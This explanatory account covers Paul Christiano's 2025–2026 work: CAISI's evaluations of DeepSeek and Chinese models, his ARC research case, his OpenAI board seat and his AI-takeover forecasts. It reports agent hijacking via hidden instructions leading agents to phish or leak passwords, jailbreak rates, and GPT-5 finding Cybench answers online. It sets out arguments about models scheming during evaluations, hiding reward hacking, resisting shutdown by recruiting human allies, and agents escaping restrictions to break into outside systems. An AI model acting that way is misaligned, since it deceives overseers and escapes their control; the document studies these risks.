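CAISI could test the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models without permission because anyone can download them. In his AI Action Plan, Trump had directed the center to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and on 30 September 2025 it published the results in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks covering capabilities, cost, security and political censorship, some of them public and some that it had built with universities and other agencies. It also looked at how widely people were using the models.

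DeepSeek V3.1 was the strongest of the three Chinese models. NIST later published scores for it alongside the American models, including these:

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5% | 46.9% | 49.5% | 40.0% |
| CVE-Bench (attacking known software flaws) | 65.6% | 66.7% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 63.0% | 66.7% | 42.6% | 54.8% |
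| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

DeepSeek was far behind on hacking but almost level on academic knowledge. It beat gpt-oss, the downloadable American model, by 12 points at fixing bugs. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported that GPT-5 mini was 35% cheaper on average than the best DeepSeek model for the same results.

The security findings were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those running on American frontier models to follow the hidden instructions. Some sent phishing emails or gave away users' passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8%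 for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had still risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". In 2024 the American and British institutes had written that their figures "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities" between models. CAISI's broader tests in 2025 could justify more confidence, but Lutnick's statement still went well beyond what they showed. The hijackings took place in a simulated environment, and the cost finding rests on one American model. Vulnerability to jailbreaks also looks less specific to Chinese models given the 2024 test, in which public jailbreaks worked on Claude 3.5 Sonnet most of the time. The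 two tests used different attacks and can't be compared directly, but together they suggest that American developers had made progress on a problem their own models had recently shared.

CAISI later found a problem with its own hacking tests. NIST reported three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench challenge by finding the answer online, and none for the DeepSeek models it checked. GPT-5 would still have scored higher than DeepSeek V3.1 without those solutions. Its lead was 33.5 points, and losing all credit for three of the 40 challenges would have lowered its score by 7.5 points.

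### What the center tests in 2026

The models in both evaluations are now long out of date, and CAISI's methods have changed too. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, combined results from hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics into one capability score. CAISI borrowed the method from exam statistics, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. A model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty, by the same formula that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017 to predict which of two clips a person would prefer. This lets CAISI give a model credit for solving hard tasks and estimate how far one country is behind another. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI put DeepSeek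 about eight months behind the frontier, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose had suggested about two months.

CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In 2025 it had found the opposite about DeepSeek's costs, and Lutnick had celebrated that result. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and published the less welcome result, which is a good reason to trust its numbers more than politicians' statements about them.

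By July, the lead had shrunk in at least one area. According to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. CAISI also tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks, how it handled sensitive biology questions, and how well it resisted hijacking and jailbreaks. CAISI added that people who run a downloadable model themselves can get around its safeguards.

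The center kept losing directors. The first director of 2026, Collin Burns, lasted less than a week in April, according to *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va* (24matins, 2026). Chris Fall replaced him and resigned in July after three months, without a public explanation. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In the autumn the center was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new name as part of an effort to change how people see the technology.

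In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had become more closely involved with the center, whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that politics or industry interests might affect the center's findings. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Its budget was only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's and no more than Schumer had announced in 2024.

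The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking why since August. The halt was either incomplete or temporary, because NIST's website now has a notice about GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August, and practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and test AI. The center is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on draft guidance about measuring uplift, which is how much AI improves a person's ability to do something, such as make a weapon. Its tests of American models still depend on voluntary agreements.

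### Christiano's part in the work

Christiano kept a senior technical role through the institute's first name change, and he gives his title at both US AISI and CAISI as technical lead. He doesn't say when his title changed from head of AI safety, and the two titles may refer to the same job. By the time he was back at ARC in 2026, he had become a part-time technical adviser to the center.

It is harder to say which tests he worked on. NIST credits the Claude 3.5 Sonnet evaluation to engineers, scientists and specialists at both institutes, and names no one. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in 2026, credits him with work on evaluating frontier models, including for national security, and on ways to reduce the risks. This nearly matches NIST's 2024 description of his job, so it is good evidence that he did the job, but it doesn't link him to any particular evaluation.

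The testing methods are weak evidence of Christiano's influence. The institutes tested models as agents with real tools, as ARC Evals had, and just over half of the task groups in UK AISI's software and reasoning tests came from METR. But UK AISI chose those tasks, and by late 2024 many other researchers were testing agents the same way.

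## The return to the Alignment Research Center and the OpenAI board seat in 2026

By late July 2026, Christiano's website described him as ARC's executive director. Jacob Hilton, who had led ARC in his absence, stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano still worked one day a week for CAISI as a special government employee, a status for temporary and part-time federal staff, but he planned to spend most of the next six months on ARC's research. He explained this choice in a public post that also advertised jobs at ARC.

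### The case for preparing another method

Christiano's argument begins with how developers deal with misbehaviour. Models already take unintended actions to succeed at a task or appear to succeed. A developer who notices can build training tasks that penalise the behaviour. The model may then learn to behave well, or it may learn only to avoid the penalty, for example by misbehaving where nobody will notice. Christiano thought evidence from the last few years had made the second result look more likely.

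A model that seeks reward in this way could try to escape human control just to cheat without a penalty, even if it did not seek power for its own sake. It would also have a reason to keep people from finding out, since its developer would try to detect the problem, regain control and retrain it. Christiano thought a very powerful, widely deployed system could probably stop humans from ever regaining control.

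A model with an ambitious long-term goal worried him more, because it might look better aligned. Models can already detect when someone is evaluating them. One that was trying to be deployed as widely as possible would behave well in every evaluation, so training would reward it and make it smarter without correcting the goal. Researchers call this scheming. Christiano argued that developers have only crude tools for controlling which kind of model they get, and can't penalise a bad motive that produces good behaviour throughout training. He did not claim that current training methods would certainly produce either kind.

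Christiano divided most alignment research into attempts to shape how models behave in situations unlike their training, to prevent malicious behaviour, and to detect misalignment. He guessed that existing methods had a 20 to 30% chance of breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of a system without the system taking over. His overall probability of an AI takeover was similar, but partly by coincidence, because sound methods can still fail if developers apply them badly, and people might replace methods that break down. He considered the risk of bad implementation one of the main arguments against working at ARC, since a new method would do little to reduce it.

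If existing methods broke down, people could try to delay more powerful AI while they looked for something better. Christiano expected such a delay to last months or years, and thought even four years was less likely than not. He also expected this period to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up most people's attention. AI systems would speed up a lot of work, but their conceptual research might be "slop", and people might struggle to check unfamiliar ideas fast enough to trust them. He therefore thought some researchers should start on a different method now.

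That only makes sense if they can already tell what kind of system they are preparing for. Christiano's evidence was his 2016 essay on what transformative AI would look like, which he thought described 2026 well. He expected the changes between current AI and broadly superhuman AI to be, if anything, smaller than those of the past ten years. He was judging his own forecast, and its accuracy over ten years doesn't guarantee its accuracy over the next few. But he also doubted that waiting would teach researchers much. He thought a model that tries to get reward by hacking into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, differs mainly in intelligence from one that would try to take over the US government.

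A commenter on the post thought Christiano was far too generous to existing methods. The commenter argued that most of what people call alignment work is building training tasks loosely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique in use looks able to scale to much more capable systems. As evidence, the commenter cited a recent wave of cybersecurity incidents, which seemed to have occurred at similar rates in all companies' models even though the companies had invested very different amounts in alignment.

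Christiano replied that he did count adjusting the training tasks as an existing technique, along with training models on documents about how they should behave and using one model to monitor others. He was more optimistic than the commenter that such work would help, though the commenter granted that it might conceivably be enough. Neither offered evidence that would settle the matter. If the commenter is right, the case for ARC is stronger, because a backup is more valuable when the main plan will probably fail.

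### ARC's plan and its odds

ARC's plan has three steps:

1. Find a mechanistic explanation of why a network behaves as it does on its training data.
2. Use the explanation to predict how the network will behave in other situations.
3. Use those predictions to define a better loss function, which is the number that training tries to make as small as possible.

A mechanistic explanation is attractive because it allows predictions about cases nobody has tested. For example, the probability that thirty fair coins all land heads is $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion. Someone who understands how coins work can calculate this by multiplication, but someone who could only toss them would probably not see this happen in a million attempts and might conclude that it never does. Similarly, developers who test a model by running it may miss a failure that is rare in tests but disastrous when it happens.

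Christiano's examples come from small computer experiments. Someone simulates billiard balls and finds that they gather on one side of the table, or runs a search algorithm that works 99% of the time when they expected 1%. He argued that in essentially every such case, people who put in enough effort have come to understand the result well enough to predict it approximately. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this belief the "no coincidence principle". ARC's first bet is that the same is true of neural networks, and that they differ from other computations only in being much more complex. At present, people can measure how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves a certain type of maths problem, but they can't work out the rate from the model's internal computation.

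The post shows why this would help with alignment using the example of a model that tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Its answers in training are as accurate as an honest model's. A good explanation of that accuracy would include the model's belief, so researchers could predict that accuracy would fall after deployment and penalise the predicted failure in training before it happened. The same idea might distinguish the two reporters in ELK, which give the same answers in training for different reasons.

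The second bet is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting patterns by hand. Training now finds much more complex behaviours automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar search can find the explanations. Christiano thought the first bet was very likely to be right but gave the second less than even odds. Some mathematical patterns took centuries to prove after people noticed them, though ARC needs good estimates, which are often much easier to get than proofs.

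He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Those goals include explaining trained models automatically and efficiently, even models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that no practical amount of testing could answer. He thought success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Taking into account the likelihood of failure and the smaller ways the work might help, he estimated that ARC's next few years would reduce the risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%.

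That is an absolute reduction of 0.4 percentage points, or one chance in 250 that ARC's work prevents a takeover. The relative reduction is 2%, because 0.4 is a fiftieth of 20. The effect is much smaller than the 10% chance of success because success would not remove all of the risk, and because some of that 10% would remain even if ARC stopped working now. For example, if success halved the risk and ARC's current work added four percentage points to the chance of success, the relative reduction would be $0.04 \times 0.5 = 2\%$. Christiano did not give those two inputs.

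Christiano argued that a gamble this small was worth taking because many projects could make similar ones. If each independently cut the remaining risk by 2%, about 35 of them would halve it, since $0.98^{35}$ is about 0.49. All of these figures are his own judgment, and he was recruiting for the project. He also thought that if ARC's approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months, which is sooner than is possible in most research programs this ambitious.

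### The seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI Group PBC, announced that Christiano was joining its board. According to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), he was also joining the company's board, but he is only a non-voting observer there. He also joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety and security across OpenAI, including the company. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee.

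The board appointment followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their restrictions and broke into outside computer systems without OpenAI's researchers knowing, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026).

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion". He didn't want anyone to take his decision as an endorsement or criticism of the company's safety practices, and thought outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they could verify.

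His main worry was AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to fully automate such research within 18 months. Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. After that, better algorithms would produce better automated researchers, which would find still better algorithms. If this loop outweighed diminishing returns and shortages of computing power, he wrote, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the network design behind current language models. He called the evidence for this very uncertain. But he expected that unless alignment became more robust first, people would permanently lose control of any resulting superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans.

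How much he can do about it depends on the committee's powers. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* quoted an agreement between OpenAI and California's attorney general. Under it, the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Another commenter objected that most of the danger comes from training models and using them inside the company. That is a serious limitation given Christiano's own argument, because automated research would happen before any release. The committee's remit covers OpenAI's internal practices, but the quoted agreement is less explicit about what the committee could halt there.

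The Foundation owns about 26% of the company, according to the same discussion, but appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Nine people, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on both boards, and only Kolter and Christiano sat on the Foundation's alone. By that count, Christiano has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board.

### Conflicts of interest and independence

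In 2024 Christiano resigned from Anthropic's trust before becoming a government tester. When he joined OpenAI's board in 2026, he kept his government job, now as a senior technical adviser, but accepted limits on it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he recuses himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second restriction is sensible, since a test of a competitor's model also affects OpenAI, but it rules out the main work of his 2024 job. Guidance on how to test models affects every developer, so whether he can work on it depends on how broadly the government reads "related to OpenAI".

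凤凰网's *OpenAI新任董事会高官：人类正在失去对AI系统控制，后果严重* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site Phoenix, said the two roles had prompted discussion of a conflict of interest, especially because Christiano had been responsible for independent tests of OpenAI's models. The column wrongly called him the head of the government center and did not mention his recusals, which made the conflict look worse than it was. Some concern remains because the recusals limit only his future government work. He already knows a lot about how the government tests models, which could help OpenAI prepare for a test. That knowledge is also part of why he is useful on a safety committee.

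Other critics worried more about whether he would speak freely. One LessWrong commenter, also formerly affiliated with OpenAI, argued that AI companies had captured much of the AI safety community and that people with ties to the companies stop describing them honestly. This critic gave up membership of Constellation, a centre for AI safety researchers where Christiano's views were influential. Another commenter thought Christiano had already given up speaking freely in public when he entered government, but saw nothing wrong with some thoughtful people working inside powerful institutions while others stay independent.

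In reply to questions, Christiano confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard departure agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, and that he had never addressed this publicly. This gave commenters a specific reason for doubt, because they feared that someone who had kept quiet about such a promise might also keep quiet about problems at OpenAI. Christiano gave a long explanation, which at least one commenter found reasonable. He added that he had held no OpenAI equity when he joined NIST and still held none, which answers the question of whether he had a financial stake in a company whose models his institute tested.

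### The November warnings

Two months later, Christiano gave the 2026 Hinton Lectures in Toronto, an annual series hosted by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. He then publicly asked OpenAI and its competitors to stop training bigger and smarter models for now, though not to give up AI. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports that he wanted developers to slow down immediately, until they had built the means to slow down later. He thought AI might go from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that companies and governments might already be unable to slow down in time.

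He also explained why shutting down a hostile AI system might be hard. The system could recruit human allies and exploit their disagreements. If a government took drastic action against it, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or a technology company.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published on 16 November, he made a more specific demand, that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. If American companies slowed down for safety after building something dangerous, an adversary could steal the model or the methods and race ahead, so the companies would find it very hard to stop. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by Christiano's account, "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's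 systems with enough access to take most of their algorithmic work. Fixing this would take months, possibly six to twelve. He admitted few people shared his view, but thought a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed on it.

This is fairly good evidence against the prediction that the board seat would silence him. It doesn't show how he would respond to a problem that only insiders knew about. He spoke as a private citizen, criticised Anthropic alongside OpenAI, and did not say where anyone at either company stood on the proposal.

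### Comparing the 2026 forecasts

Christiano gave several probabilities in 2026, and it is easy to mix them up because they answer different questions.

| When | What he was estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | Existing alignment and control methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman | 20–30% |
| September | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year, all things considered | 4% |
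| September | The same within three years | 15% |
| November | AI takeover within one year | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| November | AI takeover within one year if developers go full speed ahead without precautions that significantly slow them | "significantly more than" 10% |
| November | Superintelligence within one year if development does not slow | About one in three |

The two September figures are directly comparable and leave 11 percentage points for the second and third years. If the first year passed safely, the chance of losing control during the next two would be 11 in 96, or about 6% a year, so Christiano expected the yearly risk to rise. He also warned that the numbers described how big he thought the problem was and did not come from a precise model.

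Christiano's September estimate of 4% and his November estimate of "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" concern nearly the same event over the same length of time. Constantin's headline rounds the November estimate to "about 10%", which would be more than double the September one. But Christiano's wording was looser, and 4% is already proportionally closer to 10% than to 1%. He cited new evidence, so his estimate probably did rise, though by an unknown amount. OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. METR had also published a report that led many people to reconsider how soon powerful AI would arrive, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

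The one-in-three figure is the chance of building superintelligence if nobody slows down, and building it need not end in a takeover. The figure is still consistent with his estimate for developers going full speed ahead. In Patel's summary, Christiano thought no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. If people lost control half the time it arrived, the one-year risk would be about 17%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if companies go as fast as they can. That estimate has no one-year limit, so it can't be compared with the 10%.

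Christiano's September estimate of a 15% chance of AI takeover within three years was not a fall from the 22% he gave in 2023, because the 2023 figure had no deadline. A better comparison is his mid-2026 estimate of the overall chance of takeover, which was about 20 to 30%. If he still held that view in September, he thought between half and three quarters of the total risk would come within three years.
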